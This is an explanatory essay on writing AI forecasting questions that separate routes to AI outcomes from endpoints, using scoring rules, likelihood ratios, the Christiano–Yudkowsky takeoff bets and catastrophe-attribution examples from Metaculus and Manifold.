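# Designing AI forecasting questions that distinguish pathways rather than endpoints

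## What a pathway question asks and what it must satisfy

An AI forecasting question is about a future development in artificial intelligence, and thousands of people answer such questions on public websites and in tournaments, giving a probability or a range of dates. The best known are endpoint questions, which concern whether or when a final outcome occurs, regardless of what led to it. By June 2026, about 1,900 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had forecast when the first general AI system will be announced, and their median answer was February 2033. The site's median in 2020 was about 2070, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND.

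That is a shift of nearly four decades in the expected date, but it doesn't show how the forecasters think general AI will arrive. One may expect a private company to build it, and another may expect a state project to. A pathway question is one that forecasters should answer differently depending on the route they expect. Metaculus also has some pathway questions. One is about what type of research group will develop the first transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did), but it had only 104 forecasters in June 2026.

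The pathway matters most to people who have to act. A minister who hears that an event has a 20% chance still does not know whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance. Sarma and colleagues think this is part of why decisionmakers have made so little use of forecasts.

### How a platform scores forecasts

A question on Metaculus comes with resolution criteria, the written rules that the site's staff later use to settle it. Forecasters enter a probability and may change it until the question closes. The site publishes a median of their forecasts, weighted toward recent ones. Once the staff know the outcome, they resolve the question and the site scores each forecaster. A tournament is a set of questions on one theme, with prize money for accuracy.

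The scoring formula has to make honesty the best policy, and the most obvious formula fails at this. Suppose forecasters simply earned the probability they had given to whatever happened. Someone who believes that a fair die has a 17% chance of landing on six would then earn 0.72 on average by answering 17%, and 0.80 by answering 5%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses this example to introduce proper scoring rules, under which forecasters get their best average score by reporting exactly what they believe. The site's own rule is the log score: the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A version named the Baseline score rescales it so that an answer of 50% to a yes-or-no question earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100. With p as the probability given to the actual outcome, that works out as:

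Baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

A forecaster who believes 80% and reports 80% will earn +68 if the answer is yes and −132 if it is no. The expected score is therefore

0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132 = +28

Reporting 90% instead would lower the expected score to +21, and reporting 70% would lower it to +24. At 99% it falls to −34.

Other platforms use the Brier score, which is also proper. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Metaculus prefers the log score because it is more sensitive to forecasts below 10% or above 90%, where many forecasts of catastrophe lie. If two people gave 1% and 0.1% to an event that then happened, their Brier scores would be 0.980 and 0.998, almost the same penalty, while their log scores would be −4.6 and −6.9.

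A forecast cannot be scored until its question resolves, so forecasters may wait more than a decade for feedback on a question about 2040. A score on one question also cannot distinguish between two people who made the same forecast for different reasons.

### Two forecasters who agree on 40%

In an invented example, two forecasters, A and B, both give a 40% chance to the endpoint that a general AI system is built by the end of 2040. Both see two possible routes, a state-run project or a private company. A puts 30% on the state project and 10% on the company, while B puts 10% on the state project and 30% on the company. If neither changes their forecast, they will get identical Baseline scores despite disagreeing about who will build it, −32 if general AI has arrived and +26 if it has not.

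An indicator is a nearer event whose occurrence would change a forecast of the endpoint or of the route. In this example, the indicator is a national government taking control of a leading AI company before 2030. A and B agree on how the indicator relates to the routes. They both give it a probability of 0.8 if general AI comes from the state project, 0.2 if it comes from the private company, and 0.4 if it does not arrive by 2040 (a takeover could stall the work as easily as speed it up). These are conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one event assuming another occurs.

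The law of total probability fixes what each of them must now forecast for the indicator. The overall probability of an event is its probability in each possible case, weighted by how likely that case is, as long as the cases do not overlap and leave nothing out. So:

A: 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.2 + 0.60 × 0.4 = 0.50

B: 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.2 + 0.60 × 0.4 = 0.38

A has to answer 50% and B 38%. Their endpoint forecasts were identical, but they differ by 12 percentage points on this question, which will resolve ten years sooner.

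Suppose the takeover happens. The table splits each forecaster's probability for it into its parts.

| Case | A, before | A, with takeover | B, before | B, with takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State project | 30% | 24% | 10% | 8% |
| Private company | 10% | 2% | 30% | 6% |
| No general AI by 2040 | 60% | 24% | 60% | 24% |
| Total | 100% | 50% | 100% | 38% |

A conditional probability is the probability that both events happen divided by the probability of the condition. A assigns 26% to the endpoint and the takeover both happening and 50% to the takeover, so after a takeover A's forecast of the endpoint becomes 26/50, or 52%. B assigns 14% and 38%, so B's forecast becomes 14/38, or about 37%. News of the takeover therefore makes A more confident of general AI and B slightly less confident. If the deadline had passed without a takeover, A's forecast would have dropped to 28% and B's would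 have risen to about 42%.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the takeover favours one route over the other. It is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, here 0.8/0.2 = 4. "Likelihood" means the probability that a hypothesis gives to the evidence, not the probability of the hypothesis; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* calls the term unfortunate but unavoidable. Each forecaster multiplies their odds between the routes by 4. A's odds in favour of the state project rise from 3:1 to 12:1, and B's rise from 1:3 to 4:3, so B now thinks the state project is the more likely route. B's endpoint forecast has barely moved, so a chart of endpoint forecasts would show almost none of this change.

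An indicator that is equally likely on both routes cannot distinguish between them. Suppose that heavy spending on AI chips has a probability of 0.8 on either route and 0.4 if general AI does not arrive. Both forecasters must then give the spending a 56% probability, and if it happens, both raise their probability of general AI to about 57%. The spending is a good indicator of whether general AI is coming, but A still favours the state project by 3 to 1 and B still favours the company by 3 to 1. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter for intelligence analysts, Heuer (1999) compares such evidence to a fever, which is a good sign that a patient is ill but a poor guide to which illness it is. According to Heuer, much of the evidence that analysts collect for a favourite hypothesis also fits the rival hypotheses.

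Skillful Reasoning's *Probabilistic Models of Evidence* points out that evidence can also favour one hypothesis over another while making both less probable. Suppose a treaty limiting the largest AI training runs has a probability of 0.4 if the state project is coming, 0.1 if the company is and 0.8 if neither is. If governments sign it, A's forecast for the state project falls from 30% to about 20%, and for the company from 10% to under 2%. The likelihood ratio is again 4. Someone who watched only the endpoint would see that general AI had become less likely but miss that the state project had become more likely relative to the company.

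In the example, A and B agreed on the conditional probabilities, but real forecasters often won't. A third forecaster, C, might share A's split between the routes but give the takeover only a 0.4 chance if a state project is coming. C's forecast of the takeover would then be 0.12 + 0.02 + 0.24 = 38%, the same as B's. So a forecast of the indicator alone does not reveal which route someone expects, and question writers have to ask for the conditional probabilities too.

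The other simplification concerns evidence about who is right. On the takeover question, A scores 0 whatever happens, since A said 50%. B scores about −40 if the takeover occurs and +31 if it does not. If 50% is the correct probability, A's average lead over B is only about 4 points, far smaller than the swing from luck on a single question. We would need many fairly independent indicators like this one to tell from the scores whose view of the routes was better.

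Question writers can ask about the route more directly in several ways. A conditional question asks for the probability of one event assuming another occurs. If the assumption turns out false, the platform annuls the question, which means canceling it without a score. A scenario-linked question ties the forecast to a described future. It can ask about one of that future's milestones, which of several futures will occur, or what would happen within one of them. A milestone sequence is a set of events whose order, dates or spacing distinguishes one route from another.

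### Three tests for a pathway question

A pathway question is worth asking only if it distinguishes between pathways, someone can resolve it, and forecasters can answer it with reasonable effort.

**Does it separate the routes?** The likelihood ratio between the routes should be well away from 1, and the event must also have a real chance of happening. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, illustrate this with indicators of a nuclear war that ends humanity. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk, but they put its probability below 0.00001, so a question about it will almost certainly resolve no and leave estimates unchanged. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea that kill a few people are far more likely, perhaps 1% to 10%, but would barely change anyone's estimate. The useful questions lie between these. The expected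 benefit of an answer, which some researchers measure as its value of information, depends on both the likelihood ratio and the event's probability.

**A pathway question must be resolvable.** Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* use a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which is whether a genuine clairvoyant could see definitively if the criteria had come true. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" is hard to resolve by this standard because nobody has settled how to tell one kind of AI goal from another. The guidelines recommend replacing a vague question with several specific ones. For whether the United States will decline as a world power, they suggest asking about its rank in the International Monetary Fund's GDP tables, the dollar's status as a reserve currency and the size of the public debt.

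Pathways are usually vague in this way, and making them precise can make a question worse at distinguishing them. "A government takes control of a leading AI company" would fail the clairvoyant test. "A national government holds more than half the voting shares of one of these five companies before 2030" would do much better. But a government could direct a company through contracts or emergency powers without buying shares, and the more precise question would then resolve no even though the state-project route had occurred. If that lowers the probability of a yes on the state-project route from 0.8 to 0.5, and the probability on the company route stays at 0.2, the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 2.5.

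Endpoint questions have the same problem. Sarma and colleagues observe that "reaching AGI" (artificial general intelligence) can't be resolved cleanly, so platforms have to pick narrower targets, which are easier to reach and probably make the forecast dates too early. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* explains that longer horizons make these problems worse because the world has more time to change in ways that break a question. For instance, the news outlet whose reporting was supposed to settle it may close. Karger and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between rigour and relevance, because short-range questions resolve quickly but have a debatable connection to the long-run risk, while plainly relevant ones may take decades to resolve.

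**What effort does it take?** An endpoint question requires one number from a forecaster. In the example, A had to supply five probabilities, one for each of the two routes and one for the indicator in each of the three cases. With five indicators, the count rises to 17 if the forecaster treats them as independent once the route is fixed, and to 95 if every combination matters. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, an essay on drawing out experts' reasoning, says that bare forecasts are easy to get, but that getting people to spell out the reasoning behind them is hard. The extra work can be worthwhile. In the essay's example, an expert who starts at 10% for some distant event revises the forecast to 13% after thinking through one related event and applying the law of total probability.

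The people who resolve questions also have limited time. Under its guidelines, Metaculus rejects any question that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it is important enough to justify the time. Even a clear question that is easy to resolve can attract few forecasters. Metaculus has a question similar to the invented indicator, on whether any of a list of AI companies will be nationalised before 2030, and it had three forecasters in June 2026.

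## Which comes first: the search for a question on takeoff speed

People who expect AI to transform the world disagree about how abruptly it will do so. Some think weaker AI systems will reshape the economy for years before the most powerful ones arrive. Others think AI will have modest effects until a system crosses some threshold, after which everything changes within months or even days. Researchers call this the question of takeoff speed, and the argument goes back to at least 2008. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a debate from that year in which the economist Robin Hanson told Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, that the change would be gradual, like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions.

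### The output-doubling test

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued for a slow takeoff and gave a test for it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within one year. If output doubles in four years, the annual growth rate r satisfies

(1 + r)⁴ = 2, so r = 2^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 19%

Doubling in one year requires 100% growth. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years, so even the "slow" takeoff would be far faster than anything in modern economic history.

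Christiano reasoned that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of a technology than the best version, and that a slightly worse version of very powerful AI would change the world almost as much. Growth of 50% should therefore come before growth of 100%. Christiano thought the best counterargument was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. If AI just short of human level is as useless for science as a chimpanzee, it won't speed up the economy much. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will select their systems for it.

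The order of the two doublings distinguishes these views even when forecasters agree on a date. Suppose two forecasters both expect the first one-year doubling in 2040. One expects growth of 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% in the four years before it, which multiplies output by 2.6. The other expects 4% in each of those years, which multiplies it by 1.17. They therefore give opposite answers to Christiano's question. If both later move their date to 2060 because they expect AI to take longer, their answers about the order stay the same.

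Any year in which output doubles also completes a four-year doubling, as long as output was no higher three years before that year began. The test therefore works only if the question requires the four-year doubling to finish before the one-year doubling starts. On that reading, history mostly fits the gradual view. The research group AI Impacts looked for exceptions, in which world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC.

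The test has become a forecasting question on Metaculus, *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018). In April 2025, the median forecast from its 221 forecasters was 57%. Answering the question takes forecasters little effort, but Metaculus doesn't expect to resolve it until 2050.

It is also unclear how the question resolves if neither doubling ever occurs. *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (Kiely, 2020) asked only about a four-year doubling before 2050, and forecasters put that at 43%. A yes on the order requires a four-year doubling, so if both questions covered the same years, the 57% would be inconsistent with the 43%. Either some forecasters are looking past 2050 or leaving aside futures in which output never doubles that fast, or the two groups disagree. Someone might also answer no because they doubt that AI will accelerate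 growth, which is a view about the endpoint rather than the route. A better version would ask which doubling comes first, assuming a one-year doubling eventually happens.

### Why the two theories agreed about the near future

In late 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021) discussed their disagreement at length online, partly to find a bet that would resolve sooner. They had trouble finding one. A world heading for an abrupt takeoff can look ordinary until shortly before it happens, so Yudkowsky's theory ruled out little about the next few years. Yudkowsky also thought the future was hard to predict, so he spread his probability widely. Christiano later wrote that they had looked for near-term events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could make a surprising prediction, but had found no clean disagreement of this kind.

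Yudkowsky named several developments that seemed more likely if Christiano was right: average programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training a single AI model, and the world economy doubling in any four-year period before the world ends. Christiano did not expect the first at all, or the second until after humanity had faced the main danger from AI.

Economic growth looked more promising. In the comments on the 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered a 25% chance that automation would cause four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. That is a lower bar than a four-year doubling, since four years at 10% raise output by only 46%. But Yudkowsky could collect only once it was clear that too little time remained for four such years, which in his view would be right before the end of the world. Christiano called this "kind of unsatisfying".

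They also tried pointing to past events. In November 2021 Yudkowsky suggested that EfficientZero, an AI reported to have learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play, would falsify Christiano's view of modern AI if the report was true. But when people pick evidence after the fact, neither side has committed to a probability for it, so an observer can't tell how much it should count.

### The Olympiad bet

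What they eventually found was a disagreement about mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for high school students with six problems, and both men gave a probability that an AI would reach the gold medal standard by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano recorded the terms:

- Christiano gave 8% to an AI, built before that year's contest, being able to win gold in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 under the contest's time limits.
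- Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16% after emailing Yudkowsky.
- Christiano separately gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those years, with a rule for deciding which problem that was. Yudkowsky gave no number for this.

Even these terms left some conditions unsettled. Yudkowsky's 16% was for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano's 8% was for a system built before the contest in July. In a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a betting market about the same event, Christiano called this difference the largest point of confusion and asked to use the July version. The bet borrowed other conditions from the IMO Grand Challenge, a contest for AI developers that also required them to open-source their system before the first day. Yudkowsky objected that such a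 real-world obstacle could make the answer no even if the capability existed.

That objection mattered in July 2025, when Google and OpenAI both announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Neither model was open source, so under the original rule the answer would have been no. One commenter on Christiano's post doubted that the first announcement met the bet's standards, but Christiano confirmed the result and the market resolved yes. Both models failed on the hardest problem, so the results did not count against Christiano's 4%.

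Suppose someone had thought the two men equally likely to be right. The AI gold gives a likelihood ratio of 0.16/0.08 = 2, which moves even odds to 2:1, or a 67% probability for Yudkowsky. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84 ≈ 1.1 in Christiano's favour, raising his probability to only 52%. On the Baseline score, Yudkowsky would have scored −164 and Christiano −264, both negative because both men thought gold unlikely.

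A bet on a more likely event would have been more useful. If the two men had said 67% and 33%, either outcome would have moved an observer to 2:1 odds. With 16% and 8%, the observer had about a 12% chance of learning that much and would otherwise learn almost nothing.

But an update to 67% applies to whose forecast of the Olympiad was better, and it's too large for takeoff speed. Christiano first wrote that a win should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's own. A commenter replied that a factor of 1.05 was more reasonable, since neither man had studied the question much. That factor would move an observer from 50% to only 51%. Christiano largely agreed and moved the claim to a footnote. He thought the bet tested a few hours of intuition about a field in which neither trends nor investment had been large, so it was a poor test of whether progress stays smooth in areas where many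 companies compete.

The outcome also depended heavily on luck in which problems came up. Christiano had noticed that some years' problems suit machines, and that four contests gave an AI four chances at an easy set. Most of the 8% came from the chance of getting one. A commenter who had served on the jury of another mathematics competition pointed to 2015, when a specialised program might have scored 35 of 42 points without being able to solve the hardest problem. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) similarly found that, in the real results, the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved.

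Christiano said in advance that a gold medal might raise the probability of a hard, or abrupt, takeoff from 30% to 50%. In odds, that is a shift from 3:7 to 1:1, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. He also said the shift would be smaller if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. Few people who bet on AI are this specific beforehand. But many people expected a gold medal without expecting an abrupt takeoff, so for them the result was hardly evidence about takeoff. One commenter guessed that most deep learning researchers would have put the chance of gold above 16%, and early traders on the Manifold market put it between 40% and 58%. When the news came in 2025, another commenter admitted to having forgotten what the two theories behind the bet were.

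### Asking for the gap between two milestones

A more direct approach is to ask how long AI will take to get from one level to a higher one. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, casens (2021) asked Metaculus forecasters how much time will pass between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI, meaning one far beyond human ability. The median was 32.6 months in October 2025. In 2026, with 357 forecasters, the median was 28.1 months, and the middle half of the forecast ran from about 8 months to almost 10 years. Someone who expects an abrupt takeoff should give a forecast near the bottom of that range.

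These numbers are hard to reconcile with the same site's dates. In the 2026 count, forecasters expected weakly general AI in September 2027 and the stronger "general AI system" in November 2030 (in October 2025, the latter forecast was June 2033). Those dates are 38 months apart, but the forecast gap between weakly general AI and superintelligence is only 28 months, even though superintelligence should not come before general AI. Different people answered the questions, and subtracting one median from another does not give the median gap, but the definitions probably explain some of the discrepancy too.

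The definition of weakly general AI consists of four tests. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick judged in February 2026 that AI models had already met three: a version of the Turing test, a set of language puzzles and an SAT exam score. The remaining test was playing a classic Atari game. The period measured by the gap question may therefore not start until someone gets a qualifying system to play the game well enough, which would be weak evidence of the general level of AI.

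Suppose superintelligence arrives in January 2030. If we count from September 2027, the gap is 28 months. If we count from February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5, the model Mollick credited with passing the Turing test, the gap is 59 months. The later start date makes the same takeoff look about twice as fast.

Looser definitions have their own problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang each said that AGI had arrived. As AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out, neither gave a definition or a test. One Manifold question leaves AGI and superintelligence undefined and uses monthly polls of users to set the start and end of the period it measures. This makes the question easy to resolve, but it measures how quickly opinion changes. Tying the criteria to an outside institution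 is no safer. Metaculus's *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), which depended on a Turing test competition, resolved as "Ambiguous" in March 2025.

Another gap question comes closer to Christiano's dispute because it compares capability with growth. Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed, will the world* (2021) concerns the gap between AGI and the first year in which world output is 25% above its previous record. A negative answer means that growth takes off before AGI, which is the gradual route, so forecasters can indicate which route they expect without naming a date. The 63 forecasters gave a median of about four years after AGI, but put a quarter of their probability on growth coming at least a year and a half before it.

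### Whether output shows the takeoff in time

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that AI could bring humanity to a point of no return before growth accelerates, and probably will. All the questions about growth assume that output will reveal what AI is doing before it's too late to matter. If the argument is right, that assumption fails, and the answer to Christiano's question would come too late to use.

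If Christiano is right that slightly weaker AI would bring almost as much growth and military power, faster growth should serve as a warning. But this only convinces someone who already accepts the gradual view. If Yudkowsky is right, a forecaster watching output will see nothing unusual beforehand. The Metaculus question *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022) would help a little. These doublings correspond to annual growth of about 9% and 41%. But the question had just 45 forecasters, who gave it 61%, and it isn't scheduled to resolve until the end of 2049.

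The other objection is that growth may lag behind capability, so that a gradual takeoff looks sudden in the statistics. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* makes this argument by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI produces 0.2% of world output and that AI's output grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total output then grows by about 5% in the first year, 20% in the second and 146% in the third. Output rises by only a third over the four years before the jump, so the test indicates a fast takeoff even though AI's output grew at a steady rate. Anyone tracking AI revenue on its own would have seen the trend from the start, so revenue may be a better indicator of takeoff speed than total output.

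The opposite error is possible too. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline. At that rate output takes 14 to 18 years to double, so neither of Christiano's doublings would occur in the period they discuss, however fast AI improved. Prices add to the problem. If AI makes half of the goods people buy ten times cheaper and leaves the rest alone, the same basket costs 55% as much as before. If it makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, the basket still costs 50% as much, so measured output would barely differ between the two cases.

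This matters more now that many people expect AGI soon. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many of those who don't worry much about AI catastrophe expect AGI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. Asking only when AGI will arrive would not distinguish them from the people who are most worried. Cotra suggests asking forecasters to suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and to estimate how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. This gets closer to the real disagreement than a question about output does, but no statistical agency counts years of technological progress, so a question writer would have to choose substitutes, such as the price and energy density of batteries.

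## If it happens, what will have caused it

The most direct way to learn which route forecasters expect is to ask them to assume the outcome and say what will have caused it. Forecasters A and B both gave general AI a 40% chance by the end of 2040, but a state project accounts for 30 of A's 40 points and 10 of B's. If asked who will have built it, assuming it exists by then, A would put 75% on a state project and B would put 25%. Their answers would differ by 50 points, compared with 12 on the takeover question, and each forecaster would give only one number.

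The options are difficult to write because an outcome can have several causes, or one that nobody listed, and somebody eventually has to decide what the cause was.

### How three lists were built

Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) is about events that kill at least 10% of humanity within five years. Metaculus' *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018) asks whether that will happen, and its 413 forecasters gave a median of 35%. The rest of the series assumes that it does and asks about one cause at a time. These are medians from Metaculus, taken at various dates:

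| If a global catastrophe occurs, will it be due to... | Median | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| An AI failure | 25% | 468 |
| Biotechnology | 23% | 222 |
| Nuclear war | 22% | 272 |
| Other risks | 21% | 33 |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 10% | 283 |
| A natural pandemic | 9% | 77 |
| Nanotechnology | 2% | 183 |
| Total | 112% | |

Each cause has its own yes-or-no question, so the answers don't have to add up to 100%. Some of the excess may be real overlap, if forecasters think one catastrophe could count under two causes. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a summary by the creator of the series, pointed out that the century could also contain two catastrophes, such as a nuclear war in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060. But medians often don't add up to 100% even when each forecaster's own answers do.

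The next example shows this. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked researchers in AI safety and governance to spread their probability over a single list. They contacted 135 people in August 2020 and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and say how likely each of these scenarios was:

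- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and humans go extinct or lose all control of the future.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some control.
- AI makes a war between humans worse, and the war causes the catastrophe.
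- Someone deliberately misuses AI, outside such a war.
- Something else happens.

The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "something else", so the medians total at most 82.5%, although the means total about 100%. A total of 112% on Metaculus is therefore weak evidence of overlap.

For Manifold's best-known list, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, Yudkowsky wrote 15 possible reasons for a good result, and users bet play money on them. "Okay" means that humanity gets at least 20% of the value it could have had and that people now alive don't die or suffer some other awful fate. When 559 people had traded, the leading reason, at 17%, was that a simple method "just works", such as training an AI on human writing and rewarding it for kindness. The next two were that alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) is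 easier than Yudkowsky predicts, at 15%, and that AI systems do the alignment research themselves, at 13%. All three could easily be true together, but Yudkowsky marked only one of the 15 options as compatible with the others. A reader of *Manifold if okay AGI why*, a discussion of the market, found this odd.

### One war with two causes

In a hypothetical case, a government's missile-detection AI reports an attack that isn't happening. The government fires missiles, the other side fires back, and 15% of humanity dies. Whether this counts as an AI catastrophe depends on the question's attribution rule, the part of the resolution criteria that defines what qualifies as a cause.

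The Ragnarök question requires the catastrophe to result "principally" from the deployment of AI, according to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a comparison of forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold. Metaculus' staff could reasonably decide either way, since AI started the war but nuclear weapons caused the deaths. Another Metaculus question uses a "but for" rule, which counts an event if it would have been extremely unlikely without AI's involvement in the year before. Under that rule the war would probably count, unless the two countries were about to fight anyway, which nobody could check afterwards. Two more Metaculus questions count only disasters in which an AI behaves unexpectedly, and exclude human negligence. Their answer could depend on whether officers had ignored earlier false alarms. Clarke and colleagues would probably have classified the case as war, because people deliberately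 fired the weapons.

These rules can change a forecast a great deal. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, if a catastrophe occurs, there is a 20% chance that AI alone causes it, a 30% chance of a nuclear war without AI, a 30% chance of a nuclear war that AI starts, and a 20% chance of something else. The forecaster's answers would then be:

| Attribution rule | AI | Nuclear war | Something else | Total |
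|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every necessary cause | 50% | 60% | 20% | 130% |
| Count only what killed people | 20% | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Count only what started it | 50% | 30% | 20% | 100% |

The forecaster's view of the future is the same in every row, but the answer about AI is either 20% or 50%. Forecasters with different views can also give the same answer. Someone who expects AI to kill people directly in half of all catastrophes, and never by way of nuclear war, would also answer 50% in the top and bottom rows. A question writer could distinguish these two people by asking what will start the catastrophe and, separately, what will kill people. Asking about every combination of the seven Ragnarök causes would be impractical, since there are 2⁷ = 128.

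Another solution is to split the credit. A trader on Manifold quoted the rule of the market that inspired Yudkowsky's, under which the creator picks the reason that seems closest to the explanation, or a mix if several contributed significantly. This is fairer when an event has several causes, but it makes prices ambiguous. A price of 20% could mean that a reason is certain to get a fifth of the credit, or that it has a one-in-five chance of getting all of it.

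### Causes that nobody listed

A list of causes can cover every case only if it includes an "other" option, which forecasters find hard to think about. The *Ragnarök Question Series* had no question on "other risks" until Tamay (2021) added one in December 2021, three years after the series began, and that question has attracted only 33 forecasters. In Samotsvety (2024), a set of estimates by experienced forecasters, one participant remarked that an unforeseen cause was among their most probable sources of catastrophe, even though they had tried to list everything that could go wrong.

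In the survey, "something else" had the highest median. Most of the scenarios respondents described under it had no public write-up, so the list had left out routes that some experts took seriously. On Manifold, the equivalent option carries a warning that its meaning may change if Yudkowsky adds other options, so a trader who buys it is betting partly on how the list will grow.

It can even be unclear what respondents are supposed to assume. The survey counted any catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. A commenter pointed out that this seems to include a nuclear war in 2050 that happens because nobody has built an AI able to prevent it. One of the survey's organisers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so, and a respondent remembered being unsure. Respondents could therefore have been dividing up different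 sets of catastrophes. The organisers also acknowledged that the scenarios may not all have excluded one another.

Listing stories as they come to mind is likely to produce options that overlap and leave cases out. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen and Goldstein, starts from an argument with two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false. A question writer could then ask whether AI never became that powerful, or did but did not destroy humanity. Those two options cover every case of survival and can't both be true. They are also very broad, and a writer who divides them further, or lists what might enable or block general AI for a panel to judge, will face overlaps and gaps again.

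### Scoring a forecast after a catastrophe

The log score rewards honesty only if the forecaster gets a score whichever way the question resolves. Someone who believes that extinction has probability p and reports q expects to earn

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

which is highest when q = p. If extinction leaves nobody to receive a score, the first term disappears. What remains is highest at q = 0, so the best strategy is to answer 0% whatever one believes. A question about the cause of extinction has no working incentive at all. If humanity survives, the platform annuls the question, and if it doesn't, there is nobody left to score, so every answer earns the same.

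The Ragnarök questions avoid the worst of this because a catastrophe could leave up to 90% of humanity alive. But some causes are more likely than others to kill nearly everyone. In a follow-up question on Metaculus, the median chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people was 25%. For a nuclear catastrophe it was 5%. Suppose that Metaculus would stop operating after a catastrophe on that scale, and that the 5% applies to every cause except AI. A forecaster who believes AI's share is 25% will then receive a score in these cases:

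AI: 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19

Other causes: 0.75 × 0.95 = 0.71

The best report is 0.19/(0.19 + 0.71), or about 21%. The follow-up question's median was 50% rather than 25% when *Probability of AI-caused disaster* recorded it. Using that median would lower the best report to 15%.

Probably few forecasters shade their answers for this reason. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* put the chance at about one in 10,000 that a given user will be alive in 2100, that Metaculus will still exist and that the user will still care. Even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh such a small reward. But the score also gives forecasters almost no reason to be careful, so the accuracy of these forecasts depends on conscientiousness.

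Bettors have a more immediate reason to avoid betting on deadly outcomes, since they can't use their winnings if they die. On Manifold's *Which of these disasters will strike the world next*, a trader suspected that the prices for nuclear war and AI were too low, because a disaster of either kind that killed 100,000 people might well kill billions, including the winning bettors. Yudkowsky's market on good outcomes doesn't have this problem, because it can only pay out if the traders have survived.

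### What the prices measure

Another problem is that the market closes in 2200, so someone who corrects a wrong price may wait decades to be paid. Suppose an option trades at 6% and a trader thinks it is worth 10%. Holding it until the market resolves gives an expected profit of 67%, but over 20 years that is only 2.6% a year, and the trader could do better by betting on something that resolves next month. One trader on Manifold gave another this advice, and the second replied that they bet mainly to convey information to people with influence over research.

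Others called the market a "Keynesian beauty contest", meaning that traders try to guess what other traders will think rather than what will happen, which is sensible if they plan to sell long before 2200. Small bets could also move some prices a long way. At one point, a bet of three mana, Manifold's play money, would have raised an option from 0% to 10% in a market whose pool was around 150,000 mana. Lowering a price was harder because traders had to buy all the other options, although Manifold also has a copy of the market in which they can bet against a single option.

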